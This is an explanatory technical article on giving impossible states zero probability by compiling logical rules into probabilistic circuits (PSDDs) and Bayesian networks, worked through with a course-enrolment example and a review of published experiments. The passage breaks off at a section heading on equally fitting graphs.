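# Building logical rules into probabilistic models so that impossible cases get zero probability

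## What it means to give an impossible case zero probability

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every situation its variables can describe, often including some that cannot happen. For example, a factory builds only certain combinations of product features, and a player in a video cannot be in two places at once (Darwiche, Choi and Van den Broeck, *Knowledge Compilation and Machine Learning*). People usually know these exclusions in advance and can write them as logical rules. A model that learns only from data does not have these rules and tends to give the impossible situations some probability. Researchers who combine logic with probability look for ways to make that probability exactly zero. They call the combination neurosymbolic when the learned part is a neural network.

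Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, tested seven programs that learn from real records and then produce artificial ones. Their largest medical table held a million cases from the German cancer registries, each with a full diagnosis code and a short code that has to match the beginning of the full one. Six of the programs produced impossible records, in which the two codes disagreed. The share of such records ranged from 0.08% to 93.48%, depending on the program. The seventh, a fine-tuned language model, made no such errors, but the team ran it on only 10,000 records, and it missed more than a quarter of the value pairs that occur in the real data.

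### Four courses and sixteen combinations

A smaller example shows exactly where the unwanted probability comes from. Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams*, imagine a computer science department with four courses: Logic, Knowledge Representation (KR), Probability and Artificial Intelligence (AI). Three rules govern enrolment:

- A student must take Probability or Logic (or both).
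- Anyone who takes AI must also take Probability.
- Anyone who takes KR must also take AI or Logic.

Each course is a Boolean variable, which has two possible values, here "takes it" and "does not". A state assigns a value to every variable, so four courses give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. A joint distribution gives each state a probability, and the sixteen probabilities add up to 1. The rules are propositional sentences, which combine Boolean variables using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". An "if … then" sentence is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so the AI rule excludes the states where a student takes AI but not Probability, and it doesn't restrict students who skip AI.

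Nine of the sixteen states satisfy all three rules, and the other seven are impossible. In other problems, a much smaller fraction of the states is possible. Darwiche and colleagues encode a ranking of items with one Boolean variable for each item-position pair. Four items need 16 variables, which have 65,536 states, and only 24 of them are rankings.

The support of a distribution is the set of states to which it gives more than zero probability. Giving impossible states zero probability means that the support contains none of them.

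Some of the literature calls an excluded state, such as a student who takes AI but not Probability, an "impossible input". *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) uses the same four courses but writes the rules as a circuit, a network of AND and OR gates, and the values fed into the gates are the circuit's input. The phrase can mislead because a neural network's "input" usually means the image or text it receives, and the impossible thing is then an answer about that image or text.

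An impossible state also differs from one that nobody has seen yet. None of the 100 students in the example took Logic, Probability and AI without KR, but the rules allow that combination, and the model that Kisa and colleagues fit to the data gives it a probability of 0.6%. Escudié and colleagues make the same distinction with cancer records. Men with breast cancer are valid cases even if a dataset contains none, whereas a woman with prostate cancer is an error. A model that copied the observed frequencies would give both kinds of state zero probability. It would do worse with more variables, because thirty Boolean variables have more than a billion states and almost any dataset leaves most of them empty.

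### Fitting a model that ignores the rules

The simplest model treats the four courses as independent. Of the 100 students, 30 took Logic, 34 took KR, 82 took Probability and 67 took AI, so the model gives these courses probabilities of 0.30, 0.34, 0.82 and 0.67. The probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of taking or not taking each course. For a student who takes only Probability and AI, it is 0.70 × 0.66 × 0.82 × 0.67, or about 25.4%.

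The table lists all sixteen states. Its last column anticipates the next step, in which the rules come in.

| Courses taken | Students (of 100) | Independent model | After conditioning on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, AI | 54 | 25.4% | 32.8% |
| Logic, KR | 13 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| KR, Probability, AI | 10 | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| Logic, KR, Probability | 8 | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Probability | 6 | 12.5% | 16.2% |
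| Logic | 5 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| All four | 3 | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Logic, Probability | 1 | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Logic, Probability, AI | 0 | 10.9% | 14.1% |
| KR, Probability (impossible) | 0 | 6.4% | 0 |
| AI (impossible) | 0 | 5.6% | 0 |
| KR, AI (impossible) | 0 | 2.9% | 0 |
| None (impossible) | 0 | 2.7% | 0 |
| Logic, AI (impossible) | 0 | 2.4% | 0 |
| KR (impossible) | 0 | 1.4% | 0 |
| Logic, KR, AI (impossible) | 0 | 1.2% | 0 |

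The seven impossible states together receive about 22.7% of the probability. More data would not bring this to zero, because each state's probability is a product of four numbers, and none of them is zero as long as some students take each course and some do not. A hundred thousand students with the same four shares would give the same 22.7%.

### Deleting the impossible states

The remaining 77.3% is the weighted model count of the rules. In logic, a "model" is an assignment that makes a sentence true, so the enrolment rules have nine models. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2025) gives the general definition. Every variable has one weight for "true" and another for "false", and the weight of a state is the product of the weights of its values. The weighted model count is the sum of the weights of the states that satisfy the rules. If every weight is 1, it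 is the number of such states, here nine. If the weights are probabilities, as with the four course shares, it is the chance that a state drawn at random obeys the rules.

Fichte and Hecher's worked example also has four variables and nine satisfying states. Its formula is "(a or b) and (c or d)", with weights of 0.75, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 for "true". The two halves share no variables, so the weighted count is the product of their separate counts, 0.825 × 0.92 = 0.759. This shortcut doesn't work for the course rules because they overlap (Probability, Logic and AI each appear in two of them). With four courses one can list every state, but with hundreds of variables the count can become very hard to compute.

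Conditioning on the rules means setting the impossible states to zero and dividing every other probability by the weighted model count, so that the total is 1 again:

*P*(state | rules) = *P*(state) ÷ 0.773 if the state satisfies the rules, and 0 if it does not.

In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to a neural network's answers, using the network's probabilities in place of the course shares.

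Conditioning gives every impossible state zero probability, but the result still describes the students poorly. The most common combination, Probability and AI only, rises from 25.4% to 32.8%, while 54 of the 100 students chose it. Logic with KR, which 13 students chose, gets 0.8%. To match the observed distribution, half of the independent model's probability would have to move to other states. After conditioning, 41% would still have to move.

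Conditioning multiplies the probability of every state that the rules allow by the same factor, so the ratios between those states don't change. The independent model makes "Probability and AI" about twice as likely as "Probability only", because 67 students in 100 take AI and 33 do not. Dividing both probabilities by 0.773 leaves that ratio at about two to one, while in the data it is nine to one.

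Conditioning also raises the share of students taking Probability from 82%, which matched the data, to 97.7%, because it removes the impossible states, which include most of those without Probability. The error comes partly from fitting the four numbers before applying the rules. Refitting them with the rules in force would restore each course's share, but it takes more work. As Kisa and colleagues note about Bayesian networks, which describe the dependencies between variables with a graph, simple counting then no longer gives the best-fitting numbers. Even refitted, the model would have only four numbers to describe how nine combinations divide up a hundred students. Kisa and colleagues' own model, a circuit built from the rules, has more numbers to adjust and gives the most common combination a probability of 54.0%.

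On real tables, too, a generator can obey the rules and still fit the data poorly. In *Synthesis Without Training* (Zhao, Raheem and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a program that generates artificial rows and enforces the rules the model identified. One table, of census records, stores education both as a diploma and as a number of years, and only 16 pairings are valid. The program produced no invalid pairings, while the three trained generators it was compared with all produced some. Yet on all four tables in the study, the program came last at reproducing the correlations between columns, because it contains only the dependencies explicitly written into it.

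### Four guarantees that are easy to confuse

People use "the model obeys the rules" to describe several different properties. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026), a paper on generators with hard constraints, separates constraints that hold by construction from penalties, rejection and correction after the fact. Similar distinctions are useful for probabilities, and the enrolment example can show all of them.

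*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) states the requirement for a neural network that, for every input, any answer that violates the rules has probability exactly 0. This is a property of the whole distribution, so it carries over to every probability computed from it. For example, if a student has enrolled in KR and skipped Logic, the rules require the student to take AI. The conditioned distribution therefore gives AI a probability of 100%, whereas the independent model still gives it 67%.

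How much a very small error rate matters depends on how the output is used. One of the trained generators that Zhao and colleagues tested mismatched diploma and years of schooling in only 0.009% of rows, about three in 32,561. They argue that such rare errors can be worse than frequent ones because spot checks miss them and they appear later, when another program relies on the column.

Many systems report only their most probable answer, and a weaker guarantee ensures that this answer obeys the rules. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) adjusts a network's output as little as possible to meet this guarantee. In one of its examples, a shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2. The adjustment changes these to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. Yellow is now the most probable colour, but the forbidden colours still have a total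 probability of 0.595, so a colour sampled from this output would be forbidden about six times in ten.

The independent enrolment model's most probable answer is "Probability and AI", which happens to be allowed. But its top answer can become impossible once we know something about the student. Given a student who takes KR and not AI, the most probable answer is "KR and Probability", at 57%, which is impossible. All 21 such students in the data took Logic.

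One can add a training penalty for the probability the model puts on impossible states, instead of changing its output. The best-known version, from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017), is minus the logarithm of the weighted model count, up to a constant factor. For the independent model, that is −ln 0.773, or about 0.26. If training raises the count to 0.99, the penalty drops to 0.01 and does little to push out the last 1%. The model does not use the rules after training, and Ahmed and colleagues stress that such penalties do not guarantee valid predictions on new cases.

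A penalty also cannot make a model represent a pattern that its form rules out. The independent model can bring the penalty to zero only by setting the probabilities of some courses to 0 or 1. The choice that covers the most students has everyone taking both Probability and AI, but 33 of the 100 students did not take both.

**Filtering the outputs.** The last method, rejection sampling, leaves the model unchanged, discards any impossible state it produces and draws again. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, point out for language models that the accepted outputs follow exactly the conditioned distribution, so for someone who sees only those outputs, the effect is the same as giving impossible states zero probability. Filtering therefore has the same side effects as conditioning. Filtered enrolments would show 97.7% of students in Probability,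 and Escudié and colleagues warn that discarding invalid rows from medical records can leave some groups underrepresented.

Filtering doesn't change the underlying model, which still gives AI a 67% chance given KR without Logic. It also requires extra draws, with an average of one divided by the pass rate for each accepted output. That average is about 1.3 for the enrolments, and a filter that stops after three tries would return nothing for about 1.2% of requests. The number of draws rises quickly as the condition gets rarer. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) includes a test in which an image generator met a condition on red pixels only 1.7% of the time, so filtering needed about 59 images for each one it kept.

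## The case for writing the rules into the model itself

Filtering and conditioning both start from a model fitted without the rules. Adnan Darwiche and Guy Van den Broeck, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, and their co-authors argue for building the rules into the model's structure first and then fitting its parameters to the data. The structure leaves out impossible states, so they don't have to be removed afterwards.

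Darwiche argues that ruling out impossible situations leaves fewer situations to learn about, which can reduce the data needed and make the learned model more robust. He adds that logic can break the remaining situations into parts, so that a program can learn a distribution over them and answer questions about it efficiently. Van den Broeck's lecture slides, *PSDDs for Tractable Learning in Structured and Unstructured Spaces* (2017), list what people were doing instead: ignoring the rules, designing a special distribution for each problem, or trying to learn the rules from data. The goal was a general-purpose method in which rules matter as much as data.

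### From rules to a circuit

Kisa and colleagues introduced the probabilistic sentential decision diagram, or PSDD, with the four-course example. Building a PSDD starts from the rules, without any student data.

The first step is to choose a variable tree, a binary tree with one variable at each leaf. The tree for the enrolments puts Logic and KR on the left and Probability and AI on the right. The circuit therefore handles a student's choices about Logic and KR first, then what the rules still allow for Probability and AI.

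A student can combine Logic and KR in four ways, but these leave only three sets of options for the other two courses. Anyone who takes Logic satisfies both the "Probability or Logic" rule and the prerequisite for KR, so taking KR as well doesn't change those options. The table groups the combinations by these sets.

| Choice about Logic and KR | What the rules allow for Probability and AI | Possible states | Students (of 100) |
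|---|---|---|---|
| KR without Logic | Both | 1 | 10 |
| Logic, with or without KR | Neither, Probability only, or both | 6 | 30 |
| Neither | Probability, with or without AI | 2 | 60 |

The first two columns describe a decision node. Its primes are the entries in the left column, and its subs are the matching entries in the next column. Together the primes must cover every case without overlapping, so each student belongs to exactly one row. The node is an OR of three ANDs, one for each row, and it is true for exactly the nine possible states.

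The same construction then applies to each sub, this time splitting on Probability. For a student who takes Logic, the rules forbid AI without Probability and make it optional with Probability. The construction stops at single variables, which the rules either fix or leave free. The finished circuit is a sentential decision diagram (SDD), which Darwiche introduced in 2011.

The ordered binary decision diagram, an older relative of the sentential decision diagram (SDD), branches on one variable at a time. An SDD branches on several variables at once and groups their assignments together, which *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) presents as the central idea. *Parameterized Complexity Of Representing Models Of MSO Formulas* (2026) attributes the difference to the variable tree, which an SDD uses in place of a single ordering of the variables. Darwiche notes that the SDD is exponentially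 smaller for some sets of rules.

A PSDD is an SDD with a probability on every branch and on every variable that the rules leave free. The probabilities on each node's branches must add up to 1. One can choose the numbers at each node separately, and the result is always a proper distribution over the possible states. The enrolment circuit has six numbers to set, counting the three at the root as two because they must add up to 1. The independent model has four, and a table of the nine states would have eight.

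### Filling in the numbers

Each number comes from a count. For branch *i* of a node,

θᵢ = (students who reach the node and satisfy prime *i*) ÷ (students who reach the node).

All 100 students reach the root, so its three branches get probabilities of 10/100 = 0.1, 30/100 = 0.3 and 60/100 = 0.6. Of the 30 students who took Logic, 24 took KR (0.8) and 12 took Probability (0.4). Three of those 12 also took AI (0.25). In the branch with neither Logic nor KR, 54 of the 60 students took AI (0.9).

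Kisa and colleagues prove that these are the only values that maximise the probability of the data. A program can compute them in a single pass over the examples. Simple counting doesn't work for a model conditioned on the rules, but it works for a PSDD because every number in it is a conditional probability in the final distribution. For instance, the 0.4 is the probability that a student takes Probability given that the student takes Logic.

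The probability of a state is the product of the numbers along its path. The probability that a student takes only Logic and KR is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 14.4%, and 13 of the 100 students did this. The legal combination that no student chose, Logic, Probability and AI without KR, has probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6%.

The unobserved state gets a positive probability because the circuit uses the same probabilities for all students who take Logic, with or without KR. The 0.25 comes from three students who all took KR, but the circuit also applies it to Logic students who did not. This assumes that, among students who take Logic, taking KR has no bearing on whether they take Probability or AI. The assumption doesn't extend to students without Logic, who must take AI if they take KR.

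The assumption came from the rules and the variable tree, and nobody checked it against the data. Of the 24 Logic students with KR, 11 took Probability, but only one of the six without KR did. If the 12 Probability students were spread at random among the 30, the group of six would include at most one of them about one time in five, so the data don't show whether the assumption holds. Overall, the circuit fits well. Only 2.8% of its probability would have to move to match the observed frequencies exactly, compared with 41% for the independent model after conditioning.

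According to a theorem in the same paper, a PSDD gives a state a positive probability if and only if the state satisfies the rules. Impossible states therefore stay at zero whatever the data. Possible states stay above zero only if every branch that the rules leave open has a probability above zero, and plain counting can break this condition. Suppose the three students who took all four courses were missing from the data. Then 0 of the 9 students with Logic and Probability would have taken AI, and two possible states would drop to zero. Kisa and colleagues avoid this by adding a small imaginary count to every possible state, which here would be a ninth of a student each, or one extra student in total.

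### Exact answers from the finished circuit

In the example, the department wants to know whether students are more likely to meet the prerequisite for KR through Logic or through AI. To answer, a program works through the circuit from the bottom up. It assigns 0 to anything that contradicts the question and 1 to anything the question leaves open, and combines these values with the learned probabilities.

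For "takes KR", the prime "KR without Logic" has the value 1, the prime "Logic" has 0.8, and the prime "neither" has 0. The query doesn't involve Probability or AI, so all three subs have the value 1. The value at the root is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.34. For "takes KR and Logic", only the middle term is nonzero, which gives 0.24. For "takes KR and AI", the sum is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.25) = 0.124. Dividing these two results by 0.34 shows that about 71% of KR students have taken Logic and about 36% have taken AI, while 7% have taken both.

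The program visits each part of the circuit once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, not the number of states. With a second pass, from the top down, it computes the probability of each variable. Finding the most probable state also takes linear time. For probabilistic models in general, nobody knows an efficient method for answering either kind of question.

Bekker, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *Tractable Learning for Complex Probability Queries*, used SDDs to answer questions about counts, thresholds and parity in polynomial time. In the enrolment example, one such question is whether a student takes at least three courses. Choi, Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2015), in *Tractable Learning for Structured Probability Spaces*, showed how to compute the probability of any logical formula and how to learn from incomplete records, for which the simple counting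 rule is not enough.

This speed depends on the circuit being reasonably small. Its size can grow linearly or exponentially with the number of variables, depending on the choice of tree, so the hard computation is compiling the rules into the circuit.

### Routes, rankings and games

The enrolment rules exclude seven of the sixteen states. PSDDs are more useful when the rules exclude nearly every state and there are still too many left to list.

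Routes on a map are one such case. Each street segment becomes a Boolean variable that is true if the route uses it. The rules require that exactly one used segment touches the starting point, exactly one touches the destination, and every other intersection has either two used segments or none. Another rule has to exclude closed loops elsewhere on the map, because they satisfy all these local conditions. Van den Broeck's lecture includes a small grid whose 24 segments have 16,777,216 combinations, of which 184 are routes.

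In *Tractability in Structured Probability Spaces* (2017), Choi, Shen and Darwiche extended the approach to larger maps by dividing them into regions. Their circuits predicted drivers' routes significantly more accurately than Markov models, which predict the next street from the most recent ones. *Scalable Probabilistic Routes* (2023) has the same aim but uses a different diagram, which decides one variable at a time and has extra nodes for joining separate parts.

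A ranking can be represented with one variable for each pair of item and position. Each item must have exactly one position and each position exactly one item, so *n* items need 2*n* rules. Ranking ten kinds of sushi, a standard test case, takes 100 variables and 20 rules, which leave 3,628,800 possible rankings. With these rules in the model, Choi, Van den Broeck and Darwiche could learn from partial rankings or from stated preferences between two items, and compute the exact probability that one item ranks above another. Darwiche reports that the results were competitive with some methods designed specifically for rankings.

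The same rules can describe a game of tic-tac-toe. Choi, Tavabi and Darwiche (2016), in *Structured Features in Naive Bayes Classification*, represent each game by the order in which the players fill the nine squares. Play continues until the board is full, even after a player has won, so each game is a ranking of the squares. There are 362,880 such games, and the compiled circuit needs only 1,793 numbers to describe a distribution over them.

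They fitted one circuit for each pairing of three tic-tac-toe playing styles: random moves, simple heuristics and optimal play. They then identified a player's style by comparing the probabilities that these circuits gave to observed games. This required a series of games, since a random player can play a single game well by luck. Writing the rules took little effort because the ranking rules already existed. Only the choice of variables and tree was specific to tic-tac-toe.

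### The 2014 experiments

Kisa and colleagues tested their learning method on artificial data. They compiled random rules over 16 or 32 variables into circuits, assigned the circuits random probabilities, drew datasets from them, and tried to recover the probabilities. The learned distributions moved steadily closer to the true ones as the datasets grew from about a thousand examples to about 260,000. The 16-variable circuits needed fewer examples to get close, since they had roughly a tenth as many probabilities to learn. This confirms that learning the probabilities by counting works when the rules are correct and the data come from a circuit of that shape.

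They also tested the PSDD on 20 real datasets that researchers commonly use to compare learned distributions. The score is the average natural logarithm of the probability a model gives each test example, so closer to zero is better. On Audio, a dataset with 100 variables, the PSDD scored −19.34 and the best of the four rival methods scored −40.32. The PSDD thus gave a typical test example more than a billion times the probability that the rival did.

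These datasets come without rules, however, so Kisa and colleagues made one up by declaring every example that did not appear in the dataset impossible. They compiled the list of all examples into the circuit and then fitted the numbers on the training examples only. The circuit therefore ruled out everything except a list that included the test examples.

The training and test sets for Audio together contain 18,000 examples. Giving each one the same probability, with no learning, would score about −9.8, much better than the PSDD did.

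The −19.34 is close to what a model would get by memorising the training set. Suppose a model keeps the frequencies of the 15,000 training examples and gives unseen ones only the imaginary count, which adds up to one example spread over the whole list. Each test example then has a probability of 1 ÷ (18,000 × 15,001), whose logarithm is −19.4. On Audio, what the circuit learned from the training data seems to have helped very little with the test data, and its lead over the rivals seems to have come from the list.

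Kisa and colleagues described the procedure openly, said it went against usual practice, and presented the result as suggestive. They argued that a large enough dataset from a tightly constrained domain may include nearly every possible state. Even so, users would have to build the list of possible states from past examples, without the cases on which the model will be used.

Antonucci, Facchini and Mattei (2021), in *Structural Learning of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams under Partial Closed-World Assumption*, tried a version that respects this limit. They derived rules from the training data that were loose enough to allow cases beyond the training examples. In preliminary experiments, the circuits generalised well as long as the test data satisfied these rules.

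Liang, Bekker and Van den Broeck (2017) later ran a fairer test on the same 20 datasets. In *Learning the Structure of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams*, they trained PSDDs without any list. The table compares scores on five of the datasets. The 2017 scores are for an ensemble, which averages several circuits.

| Dataset | Variables | PSDD with the list (2014) | Best rival (2014) | PSDD ensemble without the list (2017) |
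|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | 16 | −6.31 | −6.01 | −5.99 |
| Audio | 100 | −19.34 | −40.32 | −39.94 |
| Netflix | 100 | −19.41 | −57.26 | −55.71 |
| Book | 500 | −17.38 | −34.22 | −34.97 |
| WebKB | 839 | −15.89 | −156.84 | −161.09 |

Without the list, the large lead disappears. The ensemble matched or beat the best published result on six of the 20 datasets and trailed on the rest. That is respectable for a model that must meet stricter structural conditions than its competitors, but it is not evidence about the value of rules, because these datasets have no rules.

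### Letting the data shape the circuit

Liang and colleagues' main contribution was LearnPSDD, the first algorithm to learn the structure of a PSDD from data. Earlier work compiled the rules into a circuit and fitted only its parameters to data. The compiler is designed to keep the circuit small and doesn't use the data, so the circuit can include independence assumptions that the data contradict.

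LearnPSDD starts from a circuit and repeatedly changes it with one of two operations. A split divides one branch into several, according to the value of a variable in its prime. A clone copies a node and redirects some of the connections to the copy. Neither operation changes the set of possible states, so impossible states still have zero probability however long the algorithm runs. At each step, the algorithm makes the change that most improves the fit per parameter added, and it stops when the fit to separate validation data no longer improves.

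In the enrolment circuit, a split could divide the Logic branch into "Logic with KR" and "Logic without KR". If each half gets its own copy of everything below it, the circuit has eight numbers to set, as many as a full table of the nine states, and can reproduce the observed frequencies exactly. But only one student in the group without KR took Probability, and that student did not take AI. Plain counting would therefore give the combination of Logic, Probability and AI without KR a probability of zero, and only the imaginary counts would raise it. Validation data help to decide whether such a split is worthwhile.

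Liang and colleagues also tested the algorithm on two datasets with genuine rules, Adult and CoverType. Both have columns with many possible values, which Boolean models usually represent with one variable per value, so Adult's 14 columns become 125 variables. Exactly one of the variables for each column must be true, but a model without this rule can assign positive probability to a person having two occupations or none.

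| Dataset | Structure learned without rules | Rules only, no structure learning | Rules plus structure learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −18.41 | −14.14 | −12.86 |
| CoverType | −14.39 | −8.81 | −7.32 |

The rules alone beat five hours of unconstrained structure learning, raising the probability of a typical test example by a factor of about 70 on Adult and about 265 on CoverType. Learning structure on top of the rules raised it by a further factor of about four. This is much better evidence than the 2014 comparison because the rules were correct and did not come from the test set.

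The experiment still leaves out models that work with many-valued columns directly. Such models would satisfy the rules without any logic, because the rules here arise only from turning columns into Boolean variables. The results show how much worse a model does when it ignores the rules once the data are in Boolean form. Rules about prerequisites or routes cannot be avoided so easily, because they link different variables.

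### Very small datasets

If the rules replace data, they should help most when data are scarce. In *Learning Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams Under Logic Constraints by Sampling and Averaging*, Geh and Mauá (2021) tested this on a seven-segment display, like those on digital clocks. Only ten patterns of segments form digits, and the observations are faulty. They compared several PSDD learners with LearnSPN, which learns a related type of circuit without rules. The rules greatly improved the results even with only one or two training examples. Geh and Mauá generated the data from a circuit that obeys the rules, so the rules were true by construction.

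Their own method, SamplePSDD, gives up some exactness to keep the circuits small. It builds many random circuits with a limited number of branches per node and averages the results. When a node runs out of branches, the method weakens the rules below it. In the enrolment circuit, for example, a limit of two branches at the root could leave only "Logic" and "no Logic". The sub for "no Logic" would have to allow everything that students with or without KR may do, so it would require Probability and leave AI free. The circuit would then accept a student who takes KR and Probability but not Logic or AI, which the rules exclude.

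This weakening only adds states, so a possible state never drops out. If even one circuit in the collection excludes a state, that state is therefore impossible. But the average still gives a state positive probability whenever any circuit with positive weight does, even if another circuit excludes it. Geh and Mauá found that allowing more branches improved both the fit and the agreement with the rules, but made the circuits larger.

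In a test on 102,944 matches of the video game Dota 2, in which each team picks five of 113 characters, SamplePSDD did best with small samples, but LearnPSDD overtook it by a large margin as the samples grew. LearnPSDD also did clearly better on full sushi rankings, though it took orders of magnitude longer to train. The Dota test left out the rule that the two teams cannot pick the same character, because adding it made the diagram of the rules too large to handle. Circuits fitted without that rule can give positive probability to impossible matches.

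All of these experiments test models on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. They support Darwiche's claim that rules reduce the data needed, at least when the rules are right. They mostly don't test the claim about robustness, because none of them changes the conditions between training and use.

Exact zeros don't make the other probabilities reliable. *Tractable inference in credal sentential decision diagrams* (Mattei, Antonucci and colleagues, 2020) points out that the numbers deep inside a circuit can be estimated from very few examples even when the dataset is huge, because only a small share of the examples reaches them. In the enrolment circuit, the 0.25 for AI is estimated from 12 of the 100 students.

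Some models replace single probabilities with intervals and keep the zeros exact. Adding one imaginary student whose choice is unknown turns 3 out of 12 into a range from 3/13 to 4/13, or about 0.23 to 0.31. Doing the same at every node gives the unobserved combination of Logic, Probability and AI a probability between about 0.5% and 0.9%. A program can still compute the exact bounds for any such combination in polynomial time. In a test on noisy images of digits, the intervals helped separate easy cases from hard ones.

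*CircuitSynth* (2026) uses a PSDD to control the synthetic data that a language model generates. The language model first writes example plans, each a set of Boolean choices about what a record should contain. The PSDD learns its probabilities from these plans, while its structure comes from hard rules, such as one that forbids giving a person the relation "manufactured by". An optimisation step then adjusts the probabilities to meet softer targets for the overall mix. The PSDD gives forbidden plans zero probability even if the language model wrote them. The probabilities of allowed plans still depend on what the language model wrote, so any bias in its choices among them can carry over into the synthetic data.

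## How Bayesian networks carry causal structure and hard rules

A PSDD starts from knowledge of which states can occur. Judea Pearl, another computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has argued since the 1980s for also building in knowledge of which variables depend directly on which others. In a Bayesian network, the model he did most to develop, a person draws these dependencies as arrows and then fits a table of probabilities for each variable. Pearl later gave the arrows a causal meaning, so the model can also predict what happens when someone changes a variable.

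### The graph and its tables

Kisa and colleagues draw a network for the enrolment example. Arrows run from Probability to AI and to Logic, and from both of these to KR. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing into it, and the arrows may not form a cycle. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Kisa and colleagues don't fit this network, but counting the 100 students fills in the tables:

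| Course | Student's other courses | Share who take the course | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | (no parents) | 82% | 82 of 100 |
| AI | Probability | 81.7% | 67 of 82 |
| AI | No Probability | 0 | 0 of 18 |
| Logic | Probability | 14.6% | 12 of 82 |
| Logic | No Probability | 100% | 18 of 18 |
| KR | AI and Logic | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| KR | AI, no Logic | 15.6% | 10 of 64 |
| KR | Logic, no AI | 77.8% | 21 of 27 |
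| KR | Neither AI nor Logic | 0 | 0 of 6 |

The probability of a state is the product of one entry from each table:

*P*(state) = *P*(Probability) × *P*(AI | Probability) × *P*(Logic | Probability) × *P*(KR | AI, Logic)

For a student who takes only Probability and AI, this gives 0.82 × 0.817 × 0.854 × 0.844, or 48.3%. The formula is the network's factorisation, which can need far fewer numbers than a full probability table. For thirty Boolean variables, a full table has more than a billion entries, while a network in which each variable has at most two parents needs at most 120 numbers.

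The saving comes from the missing arrows. The graph implies that once we know a variable's parents, the variable is independent of every other variable that it does not influence, directly or indirectly. In the enrolment graph, AI and Logic are independent among students who made the same choice about Probability, and KR is independent of Probability among students who made the same choices about AI and Logic.

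A general test called d-separation finds every independence that a graph implies. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, describes it using paths that carry information between variables. Knowing the middle variable closes a path if the arrows pass through it or branch out from it, as they branch from Probability to AI and Logic. If two arrows meet at a variable, as they do at KR, the path is closed until we learn the value of that variable or of something it influences. Among students who take Probability, for example, knowing that a student skips AI gives no information about whether they take Logic. But if the student skips AI and takes KR, they must have taken Logic.

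The data don't support one of these independences. Three of the 67 students who took AI also took Logic, compared with nine of the 15 who took Probability without AI. The fitted network therefore gives "all four courses" a probability of 9.8%, though only three students in 100 chose it. To match the observed frequencies, 14.6% of the network's probability would have to move, compared with 2.8% for the PSDD, although both models have six parameters to fit once the rules are in place. The PSDD's main independence assumption applies only to students who take Logic. The arrows of a Bayesian network can't express an independence that holds for one value of a variable and fails for the other.

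### Zeros from rules and zeros from absence

The tables encode all three enrolment rules. If a student does not take Probability, AI has probability 0 and Logic has probability 1. If they take neither AI nor Logic, KR has probability 0. Each of the seven impossible states has at least one zero among the table entries multiplied to get its probability, so that probability is zero.

The tables also contain a zero that no rule requires. The three students who took both AI and Logic all took KR, so the fitted probability of skipping KR is 0 for students who take both. The network therefore gives zero probability to taking Logic, Probability and AI without KR, a legal combination that nobody happened to choose.

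Counts alone don't distinguish this accidental zero from the ones that come from rules. It is based on three students, and the zero for KR without AI or Logic, which is a rule, is based on only six.

Adding imaginary students helps here, as it did for the PSDD. Adding one who takes KR and one who skips it would change 3 of 3 into 4 of 5 and give the missing combination a probability of about 2%. But doing the same to every entry would give a student without Probability a 1 in 20 chance of taking AI. Someone has to mark the zeros that come from rules and leave them out of the smoothing, which the compiled circuit already does in a PSDD.

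### Cutting the arrows into a variable

So far, the arrows have only been a compact way to describe a distribution. In Pearl's causal reading, each variable also has its own mechanism, which sets its value from its parents' values and some unobserved disturbances. To decide the direction of an arrow, he suggests asking "who is responding to whom". An outside action can replace one mechanism without changing the others.

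Pearl's example is a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but switching it on by hand reveals nothing about the season, because the sprinkler's state no longer depends on it. Pearl writes the action as do(Sprinkler = on) to distinguish it from the observation.

In the graph, the action deletes every arrow into the variable. In the factorisation, it removes that variable's table and leaves the rest:

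*P*(state | do(*X* = *x*)) is the product of *P*(variable | parents) over all variables except *X* if *X* = *x* in that state, and 0 otherwise.

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls this the truncated factorisation and notes that it was implicit in earlier work, including a formula Robins published in 1987.

Under the fitted network, 23% of students would take KR if the department withdrew AI for everyone, but the probability of KR is 48% among students who skip AI by choice. More than half of these students also skip Probability, so the rules require them to take Logic, which is a prerequisite for KR. If nobody could take AI, most students would take Probability but not Logic, so they couldn't take KR.

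Pearl shows that this calculation needs only the parents of the changed variable. AI's only parent is Probability, so the calculation finds the share of non-AI students taking KR separately for those with and without Probability, then weights the two shares by how common Probability is among all students. With the network's shares, the result is 0.82 × 11.4% + 0.18 × 77.8% = 23.3%.

The 11.4% prediction depends on the graph's doubtful assumption that AI and Logic are independent. In the records, 8 of the 15 students who took Probability but not AI also took KR, and so did 13 of the 18 who took neither. With these shares, the same formula predicts that 57% of students would take KR.

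### Three graphs that fit equally well

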